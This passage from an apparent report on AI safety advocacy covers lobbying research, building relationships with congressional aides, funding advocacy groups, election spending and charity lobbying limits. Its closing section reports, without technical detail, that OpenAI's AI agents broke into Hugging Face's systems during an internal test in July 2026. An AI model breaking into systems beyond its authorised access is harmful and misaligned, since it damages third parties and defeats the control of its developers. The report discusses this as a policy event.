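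Christian Grose and colleagues found a much larger effect by changing where the conversation took place. They worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The lobbyist asked for a meeting in the office with one group and in a local restaurant with another, and left the third alone. In each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy on social media.

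Legislators in the restaurant group supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*. An ordinary office visit was no more effective than no contact. Camp and colleagues put the restaurant effect in the same study at 12 points. The two figures may differ because one counts everyone the lobbyist invited and the other only those who came, but neither source explains the difference. Both effects are large.

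Grose and colleagues suggest that people are in a better mood and are interrupted less away from the office. An invitation to meet elsewhere may also signal that the subject is important to the lobbyist. The effect was smallest among legislators whose views were furthest from the interest group's. The study covered one policy in one state, one of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, and a social media post commits a legislator to very little.

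An AI safety group could invite an aide for a walk or a coffee, with each person paying their own way, instead of meeting for 15 minutes at the aide's desk between phone calls. This evidence doesn't justify taking aides to restaurants, and gift rules in Congress also restrict what lobbyists may buy for members and aides.

### The value of a connection

Lobbying firms often hire former congressional aides, whose earnings give another measure of what relationships are worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24 percent less revenue on average after that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as for expertise.

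Joshua McCrain later found that former aides who knew more people still working in Congress brought in more revenue as lobbyists. This supports the advice to befriend aides as well as members. However, both studies measure what clients pay, and clients mostly pay for access, which may not change a bill.

Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, use a mathematical model to find when a connection can change a result. As in their model of lobbying under time pressure, an interest group can show its evidence privately to one legislator, who then recommends a vote for or against. Unlike in that model, the group can publish its evidence instead, and a chair decides whether to put the reform to a vote at all.

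Private contact with a legislator helps only if the group can persuade that legislator and the legislator can persuade a majority. The contact is more useful the closer the legislator's views are to the group's, until they are so close that colleagues ignore the legislator's recommendation. At that point the contact doesn't help, and the group would do at least as well by publishing its evidence. However, a chair who disagrees strongly with the group may not trust anyone else's recommendation, and then the group's only chance is to speak to the chair directly.

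The model also implies that when a subject is complex and the evidence unreliable, as with AI, fewer contacts are useful but each useful one is worth more. Awad and Minaudier did not test the model on data, and it covers persuasion but not the free labour that Hall and Deardorff describe. An advocate can use both ideas. The best person to offer help with an amendment is an enthusiastic ally's aide, but new evidence should also go to the aide of a member whom undecided colleagues trust.

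### Which aides to know

A group with two or three people working on Congress could keep up with about 20 aides. Perhaps eight would work for the committees that would handle its bill, eight for likely sponsors, and four for respected members near the political center. These numbers are a judgement, but the emphasis on committees has some support. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, 24 legislators, aides and other specialists in health policy thought the state legislature used nonpartisan research mainly in its policy committees and neglected it at other stages.

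The 20 should include aides from both parties. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, Democratic committee aides will plan the hearings that Republican aides planned before. A group that knew only the Republican aides would have to build new relationships in the busiest month. Dropping the Republican aides now would also be a mistake, because an AI bill will need Republican votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature.

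A group that works with staff from both parties needs some discretion. It should give both parties the same facts, although it can choose different examples for each. It should never pass one office's draft or private remarks to another, because an aide who hears gossip about a rival office will assume that the group gossips about the aide's office too.

### What to send, and how often

No experiment described here tested how often to write to an aide. The nearest evidence is a survey of state legislators about mass messages from the public, summarised by National Affairs. Its author argues that email has made these messages so easy to send that legislators no longer learn anything from their number and rely on trust instead. In the survey, more messages made no difference on prominent issues and had a negative effect on less prominent ones.

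An advocate should therefore write when there is something the aide can use soon. That might mean four emails in a quiet year, or three in one day during a markup. A monthly newsletter is fine for people who have asked for it, but an aide who gets nothing else from a group will start deleting its messages.

Timing also affects what staff find useful. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of earlier studies, notes that academic research takes years, while a policymaker may have only weeks or months to act. In one of the studies it covers, state policymakers found all four styles of a policy brief understandable and credible but disagreed about which was useful, partly depending on their jobs. The simplest way to find out what an aide needs is to ask. Many will want five questions with a source for each before a hearing, and replacement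 wording with the line where it goes before a markup.

A committee aide might write the afternoon before a hearing to ask whether a rule that starts at 10²⁵ computing operations would cover a certain company's model. The model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI system. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the parameters by the amount of training data and then by six. With 15 trillion units of text, the total is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

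A good answer would give that result in two sentences and arrive by 3 p.m., since even a polished memo would be too late on Thursday. It would add that the company hasn't published the size of its training data, that 17 trillion units would put the model over the threshold, and that the group doesn't know the true figure. It would also name a researcher who might be able to estimate it that evening.

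Admitting ignorance is much safer than guessing. If the member repeats a wrong number at the hearing, the aide will have to explain it. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and that even a reputation for being evasive can lose a lobbyist access. A group that discovers its own mistake should send the correction to everyone who received the original, including people who probably never read it.

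A group can judge the relationship by counting how often staff bring it questions without being contacted first. An aide who replies politely to every email may still regard the sender as one of many, but an aide who writes first, as the offices in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration's pilot did, has thought of the group when a need came up. The count should include questions the group couldn't answer, because they show what it needs to learn.

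### How many of 20 contacts remain after two years

Aides in the LegBranch surveys stay an average of 3.1 years, which implies that roughly 30 percent leave each year. At that rate, an advocate with 20 contacts would have about 14 left after one year and about 10 after two. The two-year number would vary by chance, but it would fall between 6 and 14 about 95 percent of the time.

An election can increase staff turnover, because an office closes when its member loses and committee staffs change when the majority changes. Aides also switch policy areas or move to another office without leaving Congress. The surveys are several years old, so a group should replace the 30 percent with its own figure as soon as it has one.

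A group can keep some of these relationships by meeting the departing aide's successor. If this works in half of all departures, the group loses half as many relationships.

| Aides who leave each year | Relationships left after two years, no handovers | With handovers in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14 | 17 |
| 30% | 10 | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 |

In the middle row, handovers save between four and five relationships. At Akash Wasil's rate of about 15 meetings for each well-placed ally, replacing four such aides would take about 60 meetings, while handing over four relationships takes four introductions. This comparison overstates the benefit of handovers, because a successor may care less about AI than the person who left.

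The best time to ask an aide for an introduction is when they announce a new job. The advocate should ask who will take over the subject and whether the aide would introduce them in a short email. Keeping in touch with the aide who left is also worthwhile. Some go to a committee or an agency, where they may have more say over AI policy than before, and McCrain's study suggests that they take their connections with them.

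The group's own staff leave too. If only one employee knows the 20 aides and has a 30 percent chance of leaving each year, there is a 51 percent chance that after two years nobody in the group will know any of them. If two employees share the contacts and each has the same, independent chance of leaving, the chance that both will have left is 26 percent. Bringing a colleague to every second meeting is an easy way to get this protection.

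Written records help with both kinds of departure. After each conversation, the employee should note the date, what the aide asked, what the group sent and anything it promised. The employee should also record what the member has said publicly about AI and which subjects to avoid. Aides sometimes see such notes through a leak or a misdirected email, so they should contain nothing that would embarrass the group. Instead of introducing AI risk again, a new employee can then begin by saying, "My colleague sent you a comparison of the state reporting laws in May. Two of them have changed since then."

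### Technical fellows inside congressional offices

Fellowship programmes go further than any outside contact because they put a specialist in the office. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative aides who already have jobs, so the knowledge stays with someone the member has hired. It also helps to sponsor a network that offers more senior policymakers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to meet AI companies.

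A placed fellow is an unusually generous legislative subsidy, because the office gets months of skilled work from someone who can read a technical report, spot doubtful claims by companies, and explain a clause to the member at short notice. An outside advocate can do some of this, but isn't in the room when the member decides.

The experiments by Crowley and colleagues and by Zelizer give only indirect evidence that fellows change policy, because neither studied fellows. A programme that receives more requests from offices than it has fellows could choose the offices by lottery and, a year later, compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of those that received a fellow with those that did not.

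Critics object to who funds technology fellowships. Transformer reports complaints that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Other critics object to donors who worry about AI catastrophe. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in important congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation was also a large funder of work on extreme risks from AI, and critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards those risks and away from harms that AI was already causing.

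This charge could be true even if no donor gave a fellow instructions. As Lessig's objection implies, a donor who pays for help on one subject makes it easier for an office to work on that subject than on others. Even scrupulously independent fellows would have this effect.

Defenders can answer that the member still directs the fellow's work and can ignore the advice. An office that turned fellows away would probably be left with briefings from AI companies, not a neutral expert. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that he sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

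Congress could afford more expert staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025. But Kosar says few politicians will argue for more staff because voters tend to assume Congress already has too many.

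Advocates who meet fellows working in a legislator's office should treat them as the member's staff rather than as their own allies. A group that shares a donor with the fellowship should say so at the start, because an aide or a journalist can easily find out. It shouldn't ask the fellow for the office's internal documents or for special treatment. It should also get to know the permanent aide who covers AI, since a fellow usually leaves after a year or two.

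## Organising and paying for advocacy

Advocates need funding that doesn't depend on news coverage to maintain relationships with 20 congressional aides for several years. Donors who worry about AI have mostly paid for other work, above all research.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In his 2025 essay series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe estimates that the United States has about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

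Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that there were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and those in government relations or communications as advocates, and he divided managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, most professors, technical AI researchers and the ten people at his own group, the Center for AI Policy.

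Job titles are only a rough guide to who does advocacy, since a policy analyst may spend a day each week with congressional aides. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8. Counting his own staff as advocates would lower the original figure to 3.1, and adding the 64 researchers he found at three British organisations would raise it to 4.8. He has not published the list of people he counted, so outsiders can't check his judgements, but ordinary errors wouldn't bring the ratio near one to one.

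He compares researchers to surveyors: a crew of 1,000 builders should have one, but a crew of two would be foolish to make one of them survey full-time. On this view, research changes policy only by making advocates more effective, and 56 advocates can't use the work of 200 researchers. His meetings suggested that basic facts weren't reaching Congress. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

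The comparison is weaker if research has other users, and agencies, companies and foreign governments also read it. Some obstacles to a law are also technical. For example, TechNet objected that the Illinois audits had no accepted standards, and more advocates could not have answered that objection. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical work in AI governance, argues that governments urgently need targeted research to put current regulatory proposals into effect.

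*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that AI companies don't apply the safety measures they already know about. The author wants at least one advocate per researcher, perhaps three, but acknowledges an interest because CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

Green-Lowe has described the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, an even split would be best, and moving 73 people from research to advocacy would raise the product by about 48 percent. If each extra researcher adds less than the one before, the best split has more advocates than researchers. But the formula assumes that people can switch jobs without becoming less effective, and one reader of Green-Lowe's essays doubted that many good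 researchers would be good at politics.

The formula also assumes that advocacy does no harm. The policy writer Dean Ball worries that early rules would lock in a bad approach. An organisation known for advocacy may also lose its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings, a pressure CeSIA's head has felt. These are reasons for some organisations to stay out of lobbying and for donors to choose advocates carefully, but they don't explain why the whole field should have 56 advocates.

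### The rise and closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lasted about two years, had the most experience of openly asking Congress for strong AI safety laws. Green-Lowe recalls that it began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had never worked in politics, and that most of them left after the first professionals arrived that winter. The group didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

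By spring 2025 the group's staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their AI bills, though none of those bills passed. Several others invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the group sent 15. Such an invitation is a better sign of a working relationship than a meeting, because the office has to do something with the reply. Outsiders can't verify the edits because Green-Lowe followed Washington's norms and didn't name the offices.

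In 2025 he announced that the group's usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. It closed later that year.

Green-Lowe mainly blamed donors' preference for research. After talking to people who knew the donors, a former employee put more of the blame on the group itself, saying that it had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission. Two members of the founding team left early. Nobody the former employee spoke to thought the group had done more harm than good.

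The former employee also thought donors set too high a bar for advocacy in general, because they feared it would make AI a partisan issue or produce bad laws. Working from the grants that donors publish, the former employee roughly guessed that less than 3 percent of AI safety spending, or around $20 million a year, goes to direct advocacy, but was 90 percent confident only that the share lay between 1 and 15 percent. CeSIA's head thought the group's strategy was sound and its numbers were impressive, and could not explain why it went unfunded.

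Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because donors rarely publish why they refuse a grant. More than one could be right, since a donor who already doubts advocacy has little patience with a badly organised group.

Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage relationships with Congress and make work harder for later advocates. The former employee assembled internal documents for any successor, but these can't replace personal introductions to aides. The group's lobbyists presumably kept their own contacts. If about 30 percent of aides leave each year, some 40 percent of those the group knew in mid-2025 would have left by the end of 2026, and a successor starting then would have to find the rest without an introduction.

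A group could limit this loss by setting aside three months' pay for one employee, to be spent only if the group closes. The employee would use that time to introduce each important aide to someone at another organisation. A donor who has decided to stop funding a group could offer the same money as a final grant. Either would cost much less than the hundreds of meetings it took to build the contacts.

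### Lobbyists, scientists and constituents

The Center for AI Policy employed three lobbyists, two of whom had worked for members of Congress. Professionals like these know when a committee will write a bill and whom to call about it. But aides know that lobbyists are paid to be there, so a group should consider who else to bring to meetings.

Scientists can answer questions that a lobbyist can't. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to the Capitol to show aides demonstrations of AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits. When PauseAI US arranged meetings in Washington for at least 60 volunteers in 2026, one participant thought the best meetings were those where one visitor explained the technology and another the policy. The participant also said it was hard to tell how any of the meetings had gone.

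Unlike most lobbyists and scientists, constituents can vote in the member's next election. Some of the evidence that this matters comes from asking staff. A 2024 review of constituent contact relied on ten conversations with current and former staff and on a staff survey. In the best-known staff survey, by the Congressional Management Foundation, more than 90 percent said that a visit from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided member. They rated individually written emails almost as highly and form emails much lower. Staff may overstate this influence, because they have good reason to tell the public that its letters count.

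Daniel Bergan's field experiments are better evidence, because they measured votes. In the first, supporters of a bill on smoke-free workplaces emailed randomly chosen members of the New Hampshire legislature, who became more likely to vote for it. In the second, which he ran with Richard Cole in Michigan, phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for a bill against school bullying by about 12 percentage points. By contrast, Camp and colleagues detected no effect from professional lobbyists, though they didn't measure votes.

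These results may not carry over to an AI bill in Congress. A member of New Hampshire's lower house has almost no staff and represents about 3,400 people, compared with more than 750,000 for a member of the US House, so a few emails stand out. Also, no large industry was campaigning against the bullying bill.

Form letters count for less than personal ones because they are so easy to send that an office learns little from how many it receives. Offices typically record how many arrived on each side and send a standard reply. A letter about the writer's own job at the local hospital takes an hour to write and gives the member a story to use in a speech. A group with 200 volunteers would probably do better to help 20 of them write such letters than to have all 200 send the same text.

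A volunteer in Pittsburgh described in 2026 what a local group can achieve in two to six hours a week. He started a coalition in February and expected to need at least 15 member organisations before a congressional office would take it seriously. The coalition grew slowly after the local League of Women Voters and the musicians' union joined, but the first aide he met treated it as credible despite its size. The aide was already worried about AI and had been urging the member of Congress to take it more seriously, but the member kept answering that he needed to see that his constituents cared.

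After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the volunteer sent the office some of the better coverage. This led to a longer meeting with the office's AI aide, who has welcomed his updates since. He reports no public statement or vote, and calls this a sample of one. It still illustrates the pre-positioning hypothesis on a small scale, because he had met with the office before the incident and had a reason to write afterwards.

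### What a coalition gains and gives up

One of the most common questions in Green-Lowe's meetings was what some other group thought of his policy. Offices prefer bills that can pass, and knowing who supports a bill helps them judge whether it can. A child-safety group can bring parents to a meeting, a union has members in nearly every district, and a security organisation may employ former officials whom Republicans trust. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws included many such groups, and AI safety groups alone could not have matched them.

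Such a coalition finds it easiest to oppose a provision, because its members only have to agree that they don't want it. When they write something together, they tend to leave out the most controversial point. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed an earlier call for "red lines" on AI and privately took catastrophic risk seriously. But they worried that officials who didn't believe in a risk would reject a letter that mentioned it, so the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

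An official who read the letter would not have learned what its signatories feared, and the signatories would have had to explain this from the beginning at a later meeting. The other organisations had a defensible reason for leaving it out, since they wanted the letter to help them get meetings.

Alternatively, advocacy groups can make the same request and each give their own reasons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons persuaded hundreds of organisations to make a single request, a ban. CeSIA's head thinks AI advocates should also unite behind one request, and that agreeing may matter more than which request they choose. Industry lobbyists can agree more easily because most of them want less regulation.

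Suppose an AI safety group and a child-safety group both support a bill on reporting AI incidents. The AI safety group wants it to cover systems that companies are still testing, and the child-safety group wants "serious incident" to include a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. One clause can do both, which gives the bill two sets of supporters. But if negotiators then drop the coverage of internal testing, the child-safety group still has most of what it wanted and little reason to keep fighting. The two groups should therefore agree at the start which provisions both will defend, so that the AI safety group finds out early if the child-safety group won't defend internal testing.

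### Working with one party or both

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows why advocates disagree about political parties. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results and needed no votes in Congress. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. One participant in an online discussion among advocates argued that the order created lasting Republican opposition on an issue where the party had been fairly neutral.

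Another advocate, who had met Republican aides in 2025, found them open to reducing catastrophic risks but waiting to learn the new administration's position. The advocate said they disliked regulation in general and anything associated with Biden, but had no settled view on AI safety. The advocate still thought Biden's order was a mistake, because it did little to reduce risk by itself and made it harder to pass the laws that would have been needed next. A defender of the order replied that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that a company that must report bad test results has a strong reason to improve them.

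Later events fit the milder view of Republican opposition. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory evaluations of advanced AI systems, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium on state laws. The order may have delayed advocates' progress with Republicans, but they could still find support in the party.

The risk of partisanship may be greater after the November 2026 elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against the technology industry. Representative Greg Casar called for the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Such language may excite Democratic voters, but Republican senators will find it harder to support a bill that their opponents present as a blow against Republican donors. The spokesman for Leading the Future, an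 industry-backed campaign network that opposes strict regulation, also said after the election that nothing could pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

Where a group's volunteers live also affects which party's legislators it can reach. Some of the New Jersey volunteers at PauseAI US's event had only Democratic representatives, who could do little about hearings on committees that Republicans then ran. A new local group in a Republican district may therefore help more than a fifth one in New York. The Center for AI Policy met offices from both parties, and in April 2025 it rewrote its model bill to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans. This changed the bill's substance as well as its language, and advocates who want a strong regulator might think it went too far.

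### What the industry spends on lobbying

AI companies spent record sums on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | July–September 2026 | Year to September |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | – |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other figures for the quarter come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The yearly totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are sums of the half-year figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined quarterly total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings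 add up to $5.8 million. Infobae explains that Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

Much of this money goes to issues unrelated to catastrophic risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Nvidia's lobbying included 6G networks and OpenAI's included copyright. The companies also don't all want the same thing, as their executives' donations in the 2026 elections showed. But even a tenth of Meta's quarterly total would pay for several lobbyists, and a company can send a lobbyist to every office that a safety group visits.

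### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

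NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these results just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | more than $63 million, by its own count | at least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

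Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence that its spending made a difference, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI law. Both are Democrats who won in a very good year for their party.

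The Bores race was a more direct test of campaign spending. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, although his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. The loss doesn't show that the money against him decided the race, but $15 million in support wasn't enough for him to win.

His defeat also hurt the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he would give no more. In the autumn, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also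 describes a smaller network on the other side, Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. As with every result here, nobody knows what would have happened without the money.

A donation doesn't guarantee that a winner will agree with the donor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race, and he later endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Campaign money can still buy access, which is most useful to those who want to stop a bill.

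Voters' opinions may worry members more than either network does. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A small advocacy group can tell members this for free. Public First, by contrast, spent enough to fund all direct advocacy on AI safety for three years, if the former Center for AI Policy employee correctly estimated the cost of that advocacy at $20 million a year.

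### How much lobbying a charity may do

American donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, and in return the law limits how much the charity may lobby. Most charities can choose between two rules. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, a term the law doesn't define precisely. The charity can instead file a one-page form to choose the expenditure test, which sets a dollar limit based on its yearly spending.

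For a charity that spends $1.5 million a year on its charitable purposes, the limit works out as follows:

| Part of yearly spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Total | | $225,000 |

The share is 5 percent of any budget above $1.5 million, until the lobbying limit reaches its $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million. No more than a quarter of that limit, or $56,250 in this example, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular bill.

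A charity can do more within the limit than it seems, because much of the work in this field isn't lobbying under the test. Lobbying means communicating a view on specific legislation to a legislator, an aide or the public, such as asking an aide to have the member co-sponsor a bill. Explaining to an aide how AI agents work doesn't count. Neither does a balanced analysis of a bill that the charity makes widely available, nor testimony that a committee has requested in writing.

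Suppose the charity employs two policy staff who cost $150,000 each, and each spends 40 percent of the year asking offices to support or amend bills. That is $120,000 of direct lobbying. The charity could also spend $50,000 on a campaign asking the public to write to Congress and still be $55,000 below its limit. If it went $40,000 over the limit, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $10,000. A charity can lose its tax exemption if its total lobbying spending over four years exceeds the total of its limits by more than half. Staff should therefore record their hours from the start, since hours are hard to reconstruct reliably at the end of the year.

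A group that wants to spend most of its money on lobbying can register as a social welfare organisation rather than a charity, as the Center for AI Policy did. Social welfare organisations may lobby without limit, and they may support candidates as long as this isn't their main activity. Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all. But donors to a social welfare organisation get no tax deduction, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't or won't give to one. The former Center for AI Policy employee estimated that this makes about 38 percent of American giving unavailable to such groups.

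Some groups therefore run both a charity and a separate advocacy organisation, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The charity pays for research and general education, and the advocacy organisation pays for lobbying beyond the charity's limit. The two need separate accounts and must divide the costs of shared staff and rent honestly. For a group with three employees, the extra paperwork is probably not worth it until lobbying spending approaches the $225,000 limit.

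## Acting in the weeks after an incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Two days later, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on advanced AI. The full House had not voted on either bill by the beginning of December.

Many advocates had drafts and contacts ready that summer, so the episode is a useful test of what preparation can do. But it is only one incident, and a more harmful one might go differently.

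### Planning the response beforehand

In early 2026 an advocate wrote a memo urging AI policy groups to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the world's most important issue, as Covid-19 did in early 2020. The advocate had asked colleagues what they would do in the first days, and most had no specific answer beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

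The author recommends that a group write a runbook, a list of specific tasks for each of the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and update it twice a year. The group should then ask what it will wish it had done before a crisis, and start on that now. The author admits that a group will probably guess the wrong crisis, but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none. After the Hugging Face break-in, some people told the author that this kind of planning had been very helpful in their response. That is encouraging, but the author doesn't describe what those people did differently.

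A group that declares a crisis too early can damage other groups' credibility as well as its own. The author expects most groups to start too late because they fear this. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would help with both problems. For example, a group could decide to begin when a committee announces a hearing on an incident, or when three aides ask about it on the same day.

### A response checklist

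1. Write down what has happened, who has confirmed it and what nobody knows yet, with the date and time at the top. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives the dates for the July break-in. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July before it knew who was responsible, OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. A group that blamed a foreign government on 17 July would have had to retract the claim. One that waited for the timeline would have written to Congress four days after members introduced the bills.

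2. Decide whether the event supports the proposal. Go through the draft clause by clause and ask what would have been different if it had been law a month earlier. If the answer is nothing, change the draft or leave it out. The group can still explain the incident to offices without making a request.

3. Phone the aides the group already knows, starting with the committee staff who would handle a bill, and ask what they need that day. The list should now include the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the caucus plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response to them.

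4. Send half a page that explains the incident, says what is still uncertain, describes what the law currently requires and makes one request. It has to make sense without a phone call, because aides will forward it.

5. Offer text and witnesses. The text should be a clause that fits an existing bill. The witnesses should include someone who has studied the incident closely and someone with nothing to gain from the bill. For a closed briefing of legislators in September, Senator Bernie Sanders planned to include Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had taken part in an investigation of the break-in, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

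6. Find a bill that is already moving. Committee schedules show which bills are about to get a markup, and aides know which must-pass bills are still open to additions.

7. Put the next six months' dates in a calendar and write again when one of them gives an office a reason to act. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and asked for answers by 1 October. An advocate could have offered his staff help with reading the answers, at a time when most reporters had moved on to the election.

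### Incidents that a sceptic would recognise

Another advocate argued in 2026 that a policy changes when people feel a problem strongly enough to accept the downsides of the remedy. On this view, safety advocates should publicise the incidents that would worry a non-technical sceptic who cares about national security. The advocate's argument implies that the Hugging Face break-in had a limited effect because most people saw it as one AI company's software hacking another, and that the public would have demanded more if the agents had entered an airport's systems or disrupted a service that ordinary people use.

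The advocate also gives an example of a bill that stalled without an incident. It would require DNA synthesis companies to check orders for dangerous viruses. Almost everyone involved supports such a law, including the companies, but the bill had waited more than seven months in committee without a markup.

Presenting AI as a security problem affects which remedy legislators favor as well as how many of them listen. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before release. Representative Lori Trahan argued for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". An advocate who talks only about hackers and foreign rivals makes the NSA seem the more natural choice. Officials may also treat each incident as a flaw to patch and never consider whether the developer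 can control what it is building. A group that worries mainly about loss of control should therefore include a sentence on that risk, even in a note for a security committee.

### Who wrote the two bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. The text Lieu's office posted (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) has a footer dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported an intrusion and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility. The sponsors therefore started writing the bill before the disclosures, and might have introduced it that month anyway.

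The announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), doesn't credit any outside group with drafting the bill, but it includes statements of support that five groups had ready. They came from people at the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. None of the statements mentions Hugging Face, and one praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", so the groups may well have written them before they knew about the break-in. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a separate endorsement that Americans for Responsible Innovation published before the bill was introduced, does mention the break-in.

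The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has a longer public history. Its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, was a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released on 4 June. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that analysts thought the draft's rules for large developers drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Advocates who had worked on those state laws had therefore helped shape a federal bill, perhaps without meeting its sponsors.

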